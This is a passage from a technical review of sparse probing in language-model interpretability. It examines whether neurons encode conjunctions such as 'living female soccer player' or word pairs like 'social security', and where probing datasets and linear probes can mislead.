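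Sparse probing has also become a standard measure of the quality of autoencoders. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that a one-unit probe in the test suite SAEBench is the single latent that best classifies a concept. *A is for Absorption* (2024) probed latents for the first letter of a word and compared F1 across values of k. F1 jumped from k = 1 to k = 2 for the letter L but hardly changed for N. The paper interprets the jump as feature splitting, in which two latents divide the cases of one feature between them. The feature is then a union of the two latents, but a conjunction of two latents would also produce a jump. Distinguishing a union from a conjunction requires measuring precision, recall or co-activation.

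Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested sparse probing on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Some probing tasks were to detect a single feature, and others were to detect combinations of two or three features joined by AND or OR. Chanin then checked whether autoencoders that recovered the true features better also got higher probing scores. For combinations of features that the autoencoders could be expected to learn, the rank correlation was 0.48 when the probe used one latent, 0.68 with four and 0.87 with sixteen. For single features, it was 0.70, 0.76 and 0.49. One likely reason is that a one-latent probe can't bring together the parts of a combination, however well the autoencoder has learned each part. The results group AND with OR, so there is no separate curve for conjunctions.

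Some recent work has returned to studying neurons, partly because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the latents of autoencoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests neurons against the features of transcoders, which are networks that imitate an MLP layer with a larger number of rarely active units. In tests of eight transcoders on models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, the neurons did as well as the transcoder features or better on sparse probing in every case.

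The same study shows that a neuron can separate the positive and negative examples of a concept almost perfectly and still respond most strongly to something else. The transcoders did better mainly on detecting pairs of words, so Shabalin and Piotrowski extended that test to 1,500 pairs. The neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988. But the piece of web text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the word pair, while for the transcoder features it did for 75.6% of the pairs.

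## What sparse probes found for gender, life status and occupation

In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used k-sparse probes on the seven Pythia models and found single neurons for gender and for being alive. They also probed for people's occupations, the sports athletes play and American politicians' party affiliations. The conjecture about the living female soccer player builds on the neurons for gender and for being alive.

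### Names from Wikidata in text from the Pile

The labels came from Wikidata, a public database that records facts about people and things as properties with values. For each property, the researchers compiled a table of names and values from a full copy of the database. They searched for the names in the test set of the Pile, the text collection that EleutherAI used to train Pythia. Each match became a 128-token sequence ending with the name, padded if too little text came before it.

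| Property | Sequences | Labels | Positive examples per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6,000 | female, male | 50% |
| Life status | 6,000 | alive, not alive | 50% |
| Occupation | 6,000 | actor, athlete, journalist, politician, researcher, singer | 17% |
| Sport | 5,000 | American football, soccer, baseball, basketball, ice hockey | 20% |
| Political party | 3,000 | Democratic, Republican | 50% |

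All the examples are names of people, so a neuron for anything political can pass for a politician neuron here.

When several people shared a name, the researchers kept the Wikidata entry with the most recorded properties, as a rough guide to which person a text probably refers to. They also dropped names that occurred only once. Both rules favour well-known people, whom a model has had more chance to learn about. But the search matched only the name, so a text about an obscure namesake still gets the famous person's label.

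Gurnee and colleagues let no name occur more than three times in a dataset because they wanted neurons for general knowledge, not neurons for particular people. Later work shows that neurons for particular people exist. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to varied prompts about the same person or place. They tested 200 well-known names in Qwen2.5-7B, and for 99% of them the top neuron was in the first six layers. One neuron in the third layer responded to Barack Obama, even under most misspellings of his name. If Obama supplied hundreds of the examples, a probe for "politician" might well choose a neuron like that. With the limit of three, a neuron for one woman can account for at most three of the 3,000 female examples.

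The probes used only the activations at the surname. A first name such as "Mary" almost reveals the gender, so a probe there could pick out a neuron that responds to the word "Mary" rather than to women in general. The surname is also a sensible place to look for facts, because earlier work on factual recall suggests that MLP neurons matter most at the last token of a name.

This choice reduces the influence of first names but doesn't remove it. Mary Shelley and Percy Shelley have the same surname, so if a neuron responds differently to "Shelley" after each first name, the difference must come from the preceding text. The attention layers can carry information about "Mary" forward to the surname. A neuron that fires there may reflect information the model has stored about Mary Shelley, or only that the previous word was a woman's name.

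### The neurons for gender, life status and sport

An appendix figure shows the best neuron for gender and the best neuron for being alive in each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B. Another figure shows the best neurons in the same model for each category of fact, and a third shows the best neuron for each feature at each model size. The paper gives no F1 score for the gender and life-status neurons, on which the conjecture is based, so there is no number for how reliably they track those attributes.

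Probes on athletes' names found neurons that each seemed to respond to the players of one sport. The researchers then computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary and found that most of these neurons responded to words related to the sport in general, not just athletes' names. The ice hockey neuron was an exception. It appeared to be a neuron for Canada, which would separate hockey players from the other four groups because so many hockey players are Canadian.

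Given these corrections, the attribute "plays soccer" in the conjecture would probably depend on a neuron for soccer as a topic. A living woman who reports on soccer might then activate the gender, life-status and soccer neurons as strongly as a player does. In the hockey case, the probing data alone could not have distinguished a sport from a nationality. The gender and life-status neurons could have similar problems, and the paper describes no vocabulary-wide check of them.

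Larger models seemed to encode programming languages and facts about people more sparsely, while the encoding of parts of speech and compound words changed little with size. To compare models, the researchers took the F1 score from the best layer for each model and number of neurons, then averaged it over the features in each category.

Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations with opposite effects. The first is the quantization hypothesis, that models learn features in order of usefulness and larger models learn more of them. Facts about people would then have their own neurons only in models above a certain size. The second is splitting, in which a larger model replaces one broad neuron with several narrow ones. For example, a neuron for words in capital letters could split into neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet.

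The first process would support the conjecture, because larger models would be more likely to have clean neurons for "female" and "living". Splitting could count against it, because if a "female" neuron split into one for living women and one for women of the past, each would be dedicated to a combination of attributes. It is not yet known whether this happens with personal attributes.

### The missing combined probe and the same-layer assumption

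Gurnee and colleagues did not report a probe for any combination of personal attributes. Their features include "female" and "alive" but not "living and female", and they built a separate dataset for each property. Wikidata stores a person's properties together, so the same search could have produced combined labels. Without such labels, the paper has no curve of F1 against k to compare with the curve expected for a conjunction.

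The layer-by-layer figure gives some support to the assumption that the attribute neurons share a layer. It shows the best neuron for gender and the best for life status in each of the 32 layers, so each layer has one candidate pair. But a layer's best neuron may still be a poor one. The two neurons must also work well together, which separate plots on separate sets of names can't show. The figure also leaves out sport, the third attribute in the conjecture.

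The choice of layer can strongly affect what a probe finds, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a dataset contains 100 living women, 100 dead women, 100 living men and 100 dead men, and a layer has a "female" neuron and a "living" neuron that each classify 90% of every group correctly, with independent errors. The "female" neuron alone has an F1 of 0.60 for living women, and requiring both neurons to fire raises it to 0.81. If the good "living" neuron is instead in another layer, and the best one in the same layer as the "female" neuron classifies only 70% of each group correctly, requiring both gives an F1 of only 0.63. Probing this layer alone would suggest that the model has no compositional code for living women, even though the model has a good neuron for each attribute.

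The scaling results don't address this problem, since they use the best layer for each feature separately. A simple remedy would be to train a two-neuron probe on the best "female" neuron and the best "living" neuron, whichever layers they are in.

There is some reason to expect neurons for each attribute in the same layer. Information in the residual stream usually remains available to later layers, so neurons in several layers can respond to the same attribute. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing single neurons had very limited effect. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that these neurons may respond to facts computed earlier in the model.

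More recently, *It's How You Ask* (2026) used linear probes to test the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for the gender of the name signed under a prompt and for a linguistic feature of the prompt. Both probes were most accurate at layer 5, scoring 0.717 for gender and 0.988 for the linguistic feature. So a model can encode gender most clearly in the same layer as an unrelated property. This evidence is indirect because the probes used whole layers, averaged over the prompt, and the linguistic feature was not a fact about a person.

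### How personal attributes mislead a combined probe

Combining the Wikidata labels would be easy, but the result would be hard to interpret. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models treat people with several identities, describes two problems with natural samples. The attributes are correlated, so researchers can't separate the effect of a pair from the effects of each attribute alone, and some combinations are too rare to study.

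Period of birth is probably the worst of these problems, because nobody born in 1850 is alive and most people born in 1990 are. A neuron that responds to historical period can therefore predict life status well without responding to whether someone has died. Period of birth also correlates with gender, since most recorded people from earlier centuries are men. The women in a sample are therefore more likely than the men to be alive, and a neuron that responds to recent periods would pick out living women better than living people in general.

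Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B to tell whether a person was dead or alive. The probes were nearly 100% accurate when the prompt asked the model to say something about the person, and about 85% accurate when it told the model to play that person. Probes for whether the person was alive in a given year did worse the closer that year was to the year of death. This would happen if the model represented roughly when someone lived but not the date of death.

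The life status label also needs a date, because Wikidata may list someone as dead who was still alive when the model's training text was collected. In a system for answering factual questions, *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) uses the wording "As of 1 July 2026" to ask a model whether someone is alive.

Gender and occupation are correlated in the world, and models also connect them. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) tested how well models predict people's occupations from their biographies. The models recognised an occupation more often when the person's first name suggested the gender stereotypically associated with it. An occupation neuron could therefore also encode gender, even if each occupation had equal numbers of men and women.

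Fame affects how much a model knows about a person, but names also differ in whether a tokenizer keeps them whole or splits them. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) reports that, in its sample, 64.8% of names associated with white men were a single token in at least one of the tokenizers, compared with only 12.1% of names associated with Black women. If names in one group are usually split into several tokens, a neuron that responds to the last token of a split name could look like a neuron that represents that group.

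The text before a surname may already reveal the person's gender or life status, through words such as "she" or "the late" or a year of birth. In short texts about people, pronouns and similar words can carry most of the information about gender. The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that, in a widely used set of short biographies, features for specific tokens would be enough to remove gender from a classifier.

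Detecting occupations probably depends on context as well. Kantamneni and colleagues reused the 2023 occupation data with newer models, and logistic regression on Gemma 2 detected politicians with an AUC of 0.981. On a separate set of historical figures, the AUC for politicians was only 0.750. Politicians may well be easier to detect in running text because the surrounding words are often about politics, but the two datasets also contain different people.

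Context is a particular problem when probing for a conjunction of attributes, because one phrase can signal all of them. For example, "women's national team" suggests a woman, a recent period and a sport. A neuron that responds to that phrase would look like a dedicated neuron for living female soccer players, even if the model had no such concept.

### A dataset that could separate the attributes

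The eight groups of people formed by combining gender, life status and an occupation should be equal in size. Soccer is a poor choice of occupation because few women with a well-documented soccer career have died. Singing would be easier, since many singers of both genders, living and dead, are well known.

Each living person should be paired with someone of the same gender and occupation who was born at about the same time but has died. People born in the 1930s and 1940s would work well. The labels should give each person's life status as of the date the model's training text ends. The two people in each pair should appear about equally often in that text and have surnames with a similar number of tokens. The negatives should include people close to the occupation, such as music critics and concert promoters for the singers, so that the probe finds the occupation and not a topic.

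The same neutral sentence should introduce everyone, without pronouns, dates or verb tenses that depend on life status. Using only surnames would remove the clue from first names, but the model might then fail to identify the person. It is better to choose people whose first names are used by both men and women, or to repeat the test with invented people who have the same first names. If a "female" neuron fires just as strongly for the invented women, it is probably responding to the name and not to what the model has learned about the person.

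Researchers should also check that the model knows the facts. The test suite *SAEBench* (2025) does this in its test on cities and Nobel laureates by keeping only the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates for which the model's answers are most accurate. Researchers should put all mentions of one person in either the training data or the test data, so that a probe can't benefit from memorising names.

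Such a dataset would also provide a test that needs no probe. Let $\bar a$ be a neuron's average activation in each of the four groups formed by gender and life status. Its interaction, the part of the response to the two attributes together that is not the sum of the responses to each, is

$$I = \bar a_{\text{living women}} - \bar a_{\text{dead women}} - \bar a_{\text{living men}} + \bar a_{\text{dead men}}.$$

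For a neuron that is on (1) for all women and off (0) for all men, $I = 1 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 0$. For a neuron that is on only for living women, $I = 1$. With equal and well-matched groups, a large value would be evidence of a neuron dedicated to that combination.

Invented people make balancing much easier. Rahul and colleagues generated 10,000 Indian personas with six attributes, sampled independently except that each caste appeared only with religions in which it occurs. They tested the 738 pairs of attribute values that at least 50 personas shared, and also made versions of personas that differed only in the attributes under study. Because a prompt has to state an invented person's attributes, this design can show how a model combines facts it has just read, but not how it combines facts it recalls about a real person.

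### Later tests on newer models

No published study appears to have probed a newer model's neurons for a combination such as "living and female". Kantamneni and colleagues came closest when they included the 2023 labels for gender, life status, party and occupation in their tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, but they treated each label as a separate task and mostly tested autoencoder latents. Their best single latent for actors had an AUC of 0.830. Its description mentions well-known actors and other people from the film industry, so it too seems broader than the occupation.

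Another dataset, *RAVEL* (2024), already labels each Nobel laureate with their gender, birth year, country of birth, field and award year. It was designed to test whether researchers can change one attribute inside a model without changing the others, so it measures how well attributes can be separated, not whether a model encodes their combination. It would also be hard to balance by gender because most laureates are men.

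Studies that do combine personal attributes look at what models write. An early example, *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Large Language Models* (2023), gave models sentences that stated a period of birth, a continent and an occupation, and had them fill in the pronoun. It used the answers to look for if-then rules connecting these attributes with gender.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, tested whether models use two attributes at once. They asked eight models to predict how groups of Americans would answer survey questions and compared the predictions with real answers. For each pair of attributes, such as Black and Republican, they examined whether the model's errors were closer to the sum of its errors for the two attributes or to its errors for just one. A single attribute explained the errors better in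 75 to 82% of cases, including 79.1% for GPT-5.5. The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 78.4%, compared with 40.3% in simulations where it added the two attributes and 84.3% in simulations where it used only one, so its behaviour was much closer to using one.

Rahul and colleagues found more support for simple addition. Thirteen open models answered questionnaires about the invented personas, and on average the combined effect of a pair of attributes differed detectably from the sum of their separate effects in only 3.0% of pairs. The largest interaction in every model was between gender identity and sexual orientation. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a model that ignores an attribute in some cases produces a detectable interaction only if that attribute affects its answers in others.

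Neither study shows what individual neurons encode. A layer could have "female" and "living" neurons that are both active while the answer depends on only one of them. The answer could also reflect both attributes even if no neuron is dedicated to either.

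## Word pairs: a conjunction that was tested directly

Gurnee and colleagues tested word pairs, a simpler kind of conjunction, but reported no probe for a combination of personal attributes. The phrase "social security" is two tokens long. It is present at the second token only if the current token is "security" and the previous token is "social". Either condition can hold without the other, as in "national security" and "social media", just as a person can be female without being alive.

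Models have to recognise many such sequences because tokens often don't match units of meaning. Even "Harvard", normally a single token, becomes "Har" and "vard" when no space precedes it. Researchers call the joining of tokens into meaningful units detokenization, and Gurnee and colleagues believe it is one of the main functions of early MLP layers.

A single neuron can compute the conjunction once an attention layer has copied information about the previous token to the current position. Let $x$ be 1 if the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let $y$ be 1 if the current token is "security" and 0 otherwise. A neuron with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 gives

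$$\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1),$$

where ReLU is a nonlinearity much like the GELU that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is 1 if both words are there and 0 in every other case. The first MLP layer in Pythia can't do this, since it receives only the current token. The search for pairs therefore starts at the second layer, which the paper numbers layer 1.

### Twenty-one pairs and their near misses

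The researchers chose the pairs from the thousand most common two-word sequences in the test set of the Pile. They kept only pairs in which neither word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more, so that one word alone would not identify the pair. From these they hand-picked 21 pairs whose meaning differs clearly from that of the separate words, such as "blood pressure", "living room" and "prime factors".

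For each pair, the dataset was designed to have 2,000 short sequences ending in that pair, 4,000 in which only the first word matched, and 4,000 in which only the second word matched. The total is 167,959 sequences instead of 210,000, so some pairs probably had fewer than planned. The probes took the activations at the last token as input.

Because all the negatives are near misses, it is easy to calculate how neurons for single words would score. A neuron that fires whenever the current token is "security" fires for all 2,000 positives and for 4,000 negatives. Its precision is one third and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.50. A neuron that fires whenever the previous token is "social" has the same score. Using both neurons together gives an F1 of 1.00, as does using a single neuron for the pair.

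For each pair, Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that distinguished the pair from its near misses almost perfectly. Neurons that respond to single words could not have done that. This dataset alone might suggest that every pair has several dedicated neurons.

A much wider range of text showed otherwise. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia 70M responds to "prime factors", but also to "International Coven" and a huge variety of other unrelated phrases. Its strongest activations don't reveal this variety. In 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the top 20 were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would probably have concluded that the neuron detects a German spelling pattern.

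### Why three unreliable neurons give a reliable sum

The paper's main example is a group of three neurons in one layer. Each responds to "social security" but mostly not to either word without the other. Each also responds to other phrases, possibly more strongly to some of them than to "social security". But the sum of the three neurons' activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

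The sum works because the neurons have different false alarms. Here is an invented example:

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| prime factors | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| living room | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| credit card | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| social media | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| national security | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

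No threshold on neuron A alone can pick out "social security", because "prime factors" activates it more strongly. The same is true of neurons B and C, which "credit card" activates more strongly. But "social security" is the only phrase that activates all three neurons, so a threshold of 2.5 on the sum of their activations separates it from the other phrases.

If each neuron fires for one phrase in a hundred, independently of the others, two given neurons fire together for one phrase in ten thousand, and three for one in a million. A layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, which form about 92 billion sets of three. The layer could therefore detect far more phrases than it has neurons, although it could not reliably distinguish phrases whose sets of neurons overlap too much.

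The sum can still fail, because another phrase that made neuron A fire at 4.0 would pass the threshold even if B and C did not fire. Adding more neurons makes this less likely, because each one raises the total for "social security" but rarely for any particular false alarm. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model may use more neurons than correct classification requires because a wide gap between these totals gives later layers a cleaner signal.

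Later layers receive such sums automatically, because the MLP's second matrix adds up its neurons' contributions. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, gives an example in an interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. Two neurons respond to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and two to the Eiffel Tower, with one neuron in common. A mention of Yudkowsky adds 2 in the residual stream's "Yudkowsky" direction, while a mention of the Eiffel Tower adds only 1.

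The evidence would be stronger with another control, because in a layer with thousands of polysemantic neurons, a search for almost any word pair may find a few that respond to it by chance. Nanda told The Inside View that the paper should probably have compared known phrases with random combinations such as "social Johnson". If the model has neurons specifically for the known phrases, sparse probes should detect those phrases much more easily than the random combinations.

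### The comparison with a random basis

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues answer this objection in two parts. First, they argue that there must be more features than neurons. GPT-3, for example, has about 5 million neurons and probably stores facts about more than 5 million people. This makes their claim plausible but doesn't prove it, since nobody counted the features.

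The second part is the comparison mentioned earlier between single neurons and random mixtures of neurons. The researchers made the mixtures by multiplying the activations of early layers in Pythia 1B by a random square matrix. For both the original neurons and five random mixtures, they trained one-entry probes for the word pairs on the 100 entries with the largest mean difference and kept the 50 best F1 scores. The original neurons scored higher.

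Usually, one to five neurons stood out for a pair, but the rest of the top 50 also had high scores. In a related test, the researchers added neurons to the probe and measured its loss, which also accounts for how confident the predictions are. The loss fell steadily up to a certain number of neurons and then stopped falling. They suggest that this number may be how many neurons the model uses for a pair.

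The paper warns that the task was easy because the probes only had to distinguish a pair from its near misses, not from all other phrases. The surrounding text may also have given clues that helped the random mixtures. Both would make the neurons' advantage look smaller than it is. The comparison supports the view that early layers encode pairs in small groups of neurons, but only the wider text showed whether those neurons also respond to other phrases.

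### The weights and biases of early layers

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. They started from an idealised case in which a network stores $n$ features in just two dimensions, and exactly one feature is present at a time. Each feature gets a vector of length $\alpha$, and the vectors are evenly spaced around a circle. To read feature $j$ when feature $i$ is present, the network computes

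$$\text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b) = \text{ReLU}(\alpha^2\cos\theta_{ij} + b),$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two vectors. The result should be 1 for the feature that is present and 0 for all others. The nearest neighbours, at an angle of $2\pi/n$, are the hardest to silence. This requires

$$b = -\alpha^2\cos(2\pi/n) \quad\text{and}\quad \alpha^2\bigl(1 - \cos(2\pi/n)\bigr) = 1.$$

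Fitting in more features takes larger weights and a more negative bias. For five features, the vectors have a length of about 1.2 and the bias is about −0.45. For a hundred features, the length is about 22.5 and the bias is about −506.

The researchers multiplied the length of each neuron's input weight vector by its bias and found a striking difference in early layers, in the direction this construction predicts. They conclude that the first quarter of the MLP layers probably uses much more superposition than the rest.

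The paper also lists several reasons for caution. The construction describes storage in the residual stream and gives each feature its own neuron, so it doesn't directly describe features that share neurons. Other factors could produce the same weights, and some kinds of superposition might not produce them.

Later findings further weaken the signature as evidence. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) looked for neurons that behave alike in models trained from different random starting points. These neurons were usually easy to interpret and had the activation patterns expected of monosemantic neurons. They also had large weights and strongly negative biases compared with other neurons in the same layer. A dedicated neuron for "social security" would also need a negative bias, like the −1 in the formula above, so the signature may partly reflect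 how rarely a neuron fires.

### Neurons that combine the words themselves

The group of neurons for "social security" is small and lies in a single layer, as the conjecture about the living female soccer player requires. But in the conjecture, each neuron tracks one attribute, and adding the neurons together produces the conjunction. Each neuron in the word-pair group already combines the two words, and adding the neurons together removes their false alarms.

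Experiments on whole layers also suggest that the MLP combines the tokens. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split single-token words in two and measured how closely the model's late activations matched those for the intact word. Llama 2 7B reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or", but not "error" from "err" and "or". For pairs like this, where the two words share a token, they copied activations from the successful run into the failed one and checked whether the word from the successful run emerged. When the words shared their last token, copying the attention output of layer 1 closed 53% of the gap. When they shared their first token, copying the attention output closed only 1%, while copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention thus brings in the earlier token, and the MLP combines it with the current one. The same two stages appeared in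 all twelve models tested.

The match with the intact word improved smoothly as Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output up to its normal strength, so they describe the combination as continuous rather than switch-like. But they scaled the output after the neurons' cut-offs, so single neurons could still compute a fairly sharp AND. The experiment also doesn't show how many neurons take part, or whether words that always take several tokens work the same way.

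In their 2024 study of GPT-2 models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for single words. Neurons for the current token were mainly in the first two layers, and neurons for the previous token were mostly in layers 4 to 6. Because the two kinds tend to lie in different layers, a probe that reads only one layer would often miss a word pair encoded by one neuron of each kind.

Some models may also have dedicated neurons for phrases. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT, a family of models from Meta with up to 66 billion parameters. The largest had 5,351 neurons that responded almost exclusively to one to five tokens, usually variants of one word. Larger models also had more neurons that responded to a small set of three-token sequences. But this set could include up to 50 sequences, so such a neuron might respond to several phrases, or just to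 a rare word that few sequences end in. The test also used only about 5 million tokens, compared with the 300 million behind the 2023 picture of neuron 111, so it could more easily have missed rare responses.

### Why word pairs can share neurons

Features that share neurons can interfere in the two ways described earlier: alternating interference, when only one feature is present, and simultaneous interference, when both are.

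Suppose the directions of features A and B overlap. Reading A then gives 0 when neither feature is present, 0.3 when only B is, 1.0 when only A is, and 1.3 when both are. A neuron can remove the alternating interference (the 0.3 when only B is present) by subtracting 0.5, setting negative results to zero and doubling the rest, which changes the four readings to 0, 0, 1.0 and 1.6. The reading is now correct when only B is present, but still too high when both are.

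Word pairs never have this second problem, because at most one pair can end at each position. For example, a token can't end both "social security" and "blood pressure". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron.

Word pairs are also either present or absent, which makes them easier to store in shared neurons than graded features, whose weak true signals can look like strong interference. Gurnee and colleagues add that a yes-or-no property, such as whether a text is in French, may behave like a graded one if the model has to infer it from many small clues. Whether someone is alive may well behave this way when the model has only indirect evidence that they have died.

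The features "female" and "living" also often occur together. If two independent features are each present with probability $p$, exactly one is present with probability $2p(1-p)$ and both with probability $p^2$. For features present one time in a thousand, exactly one is present about 2,000 times as often as both. For "female" and "living" in a balanced set of people, $p$ is one half, so exactly one is present only twice as often as both, and simultaneous interference would affect a quarter of the people in the set.

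*Toy Models of Superposition* tested features that always occur together. In one network, two sets of ten such features shared ten dimensions. Directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and they overlapped with directions in the other set. Small networks with too few dimensions for this placed features that occur together side by side or merged them into one. This supports the earlier prediction of separate directions for "female" and "living", at least if the layer has enough dimensions.

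Co-occurrence alone doesn't rule out shared neurons. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress more realistic data, namely lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. Words that often occur together ended up with overlapping directions, especially when the network had few dimensions or when training penalised large weights. The overlap helped the networks reconstruct the lists, since the presence of "December" is evidence for "Christmas". "Living" might likewise overlap with "born recently", but gender is much weaker evidence of whether someone is alive, so "female" and "living" would gain less from overlapping.

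### From word pairs to people

The word-pair result shows that a few neurons in one layer can encode a conjunction even when none of them represents any of its parts. But there is much less reason to expect such a group of neurons for people, whose attributes are few, often a matter of degree, and frequently present together.

A person's name is itself a sequence of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues note that a neuron that detects "Eiffel Tower" may also write "is in Paris" to the residual stream. Neurons that detect a particular woman's name could similarly write both "female" and "living". The model would then have both attributes without having computed their conjunction, and a later layer might or might not combine them.

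The design of the word-pair experiment could be used directly to look for a neuron that responds to living women. With 2,000 living women, 4,000 dead women and 4,000 living men, a perfect "female" neuron or a perfect "living" neuron would again have an F1 of 0.50. If the groups were matched for period and context and a neuron scored well above 0.50, it would probably be responding to the combination itself, though it might also respond to unrelated things.

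## What a linear probe's success shows about a conjunction

Suppose a three-neuron probe for living female soccer players, trained on well-matched groups of people, scored almost perfectly. That result would fit the 2023 conjecture, but it would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe itself can combine the attributes.

### Four cases and one threshold

Let $x$ be 1 if a person is female and 0 if not, and let $y$ be 1 if the person is living and 0 if not. Assume the layer has a separate direction for each attribute, so a probe can read both values without error.

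| Person | $x$ | $y$ | $x + y$ | Living woman? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead man | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Dead woman | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Living man | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Living woman | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

A linear probe that adds the values of two attributes, each 0 or 1, and sets its threshold at 1.5 classifies all four cases correctly, even though the layer has not computed the conjunction. The same method works for any two attributes, however unrelated. If a layer has separate directions for 100 attributes, linear probes can detect all 4,950 pairs and all 161,700 triples.

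From this code, a linear probe can compute 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two attributes. The exceptions are XOR, which is true when exactly one attribute holds, and its opposite. The probe can't compute these for the same reason it can't pick out the mixed set of black circles and white triangles.

Gurnee and colleagues warn in an appendix that a nonlinear probe may compute a complicated feature from simpler ones that the model represents. In the extreme case, GPT-3 could serve as a "probe" on the token embeddings and would find almost anything. They add that linear probes have the same problem. If a model has one direction for "red" and another for "triangle", a linear probe on the sum of the two may seem to reveal a "red triangle" feature. This is the reverse of Olah's case, in which a probe for "red" succeeds by adding up neurons for red shapes.

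The warning applies to the example of living female soccer players. If one layer had a separate neuron for each of the three attributes, a probe's accuracy would rise as expected from one neuron to three, whether or not the model ever combined the attributes. Once someone had checked the neurons' false positives, the rise would support the claim that the layer has a neuron for each attribute, but it would not show that the model treats living female soccer players as a category.

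The three neurons "represent" the combined concept if representing a concept only means that a later linear unit could pick it out. If it means that the layer has computed the conjunction, a probe's accuracy can't show whether they do.

### Separability and readability within a small error

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives two definitions that make this difference precise. Let $a(s)$ be the activation vector for an input $s$, and let $f(s)$ be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not.

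A feature is weakly linearly represented, or linearly separable, if some vector $r$ gives every positive example a higher score than every negative one:

$$r \cdot a(s) < r \cdot a(s') \quad\text{whenever } f(s) = 0 \text{ and } f(s') = 1.$$

A feature is $\varepsilon$-linearly represented if some vector $r$, together with a constant that the notation leaves out, recovers its value to within $\varepsilon$ on every input:

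$$|r \cdot a(s) - f(s)| < \varepsilon.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is at most one half, the second definition implies the first, since a threshold of one half then separates the examples. The reverse doesn't hold, because weak representation allows an arbitrarily small gap between positives and negatives.

When two attributes have separate, exact directions, their AND is linearly separable, as the threshold of 1.5 shows. But a linear readout can't recover its value closely. Any readout of the two attributes has the form $g = c + ux + vy$, so its values in the four cases satisfy

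$$g_{11} - g_{10} - g_{01} + g_{00} = 0.$$

The AND itself has the values 1, 0, 0 and 0 in the same order, which give 1 instead of 0. If $e$ is the readout's value minus the correct value in each case, then

$$e_{11} - e_{10} - e_{01} + e_{00} = -1.$$

Because the four errors combine to −1, even the best linear readout must be off by at least 1/4 in some case. The readout $g = (x + y)/2 - 1/4$ achieves this bound. It gives −1/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4, each 1/4 away from the correct value.

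For three attributes, the smallest possible worst-case error is 1/3. The best linear readout is $(s-1)/3$, where $s$ is the number of attributes present, so it gives −1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3 for zero to three attributes. For $m$ attributes, the smallest possible worst-case error is $(m-1)/(2m)$, which approaches one half as $m$ grows. The gap between the targets and the nearest non-targets is then $1/m$, so the conjunction remains separable but becomes harder to read when there is noise.

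By contrast, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$ recovers the AND exactly. This suggests replacing the classifier with a regression that predicts the value of the AND. If the four groups are equal in size, a purely additive code can explain at most two thirds of the variance in that value. For three attributes and eight equal groups, the limit is three sevenths, or about 43%. A classifier could reach an F1 of 1.00 in all these cases, but a regression that clearly exceeded the limit on new data would show that the layer contains more than the sum of the attributes.

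### When the attributes are only weakly represented

The threshold of 1.5 also depends on the probe reading the attributes accurately. If it reads each of two attributes to within $\varepsilon$, the sum exceeds $2 - 2\varepsilon$ for every target and stays below $1 + 2\varepsilon$ for everyone else. These ranges are guaranteed not to overlap only if $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/4. With three attributes, $\varepsilon$ must be at most 1/6.

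A conjunction can fail to be linearly separable even when each of its attributes is separable. Hänni and colleagues give the example of a square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1, and each feature is present when its coordinate is positive. The points (0.9, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.9) each have only one feature, but the point halfway between them, (0.4, 0.4), has both. A flat boundary that puts the two outer points on one side must put the midpoint there too, so it cannot separate the AND. Life status could behave like this if the model's evidence is strong for some people and weak for others.

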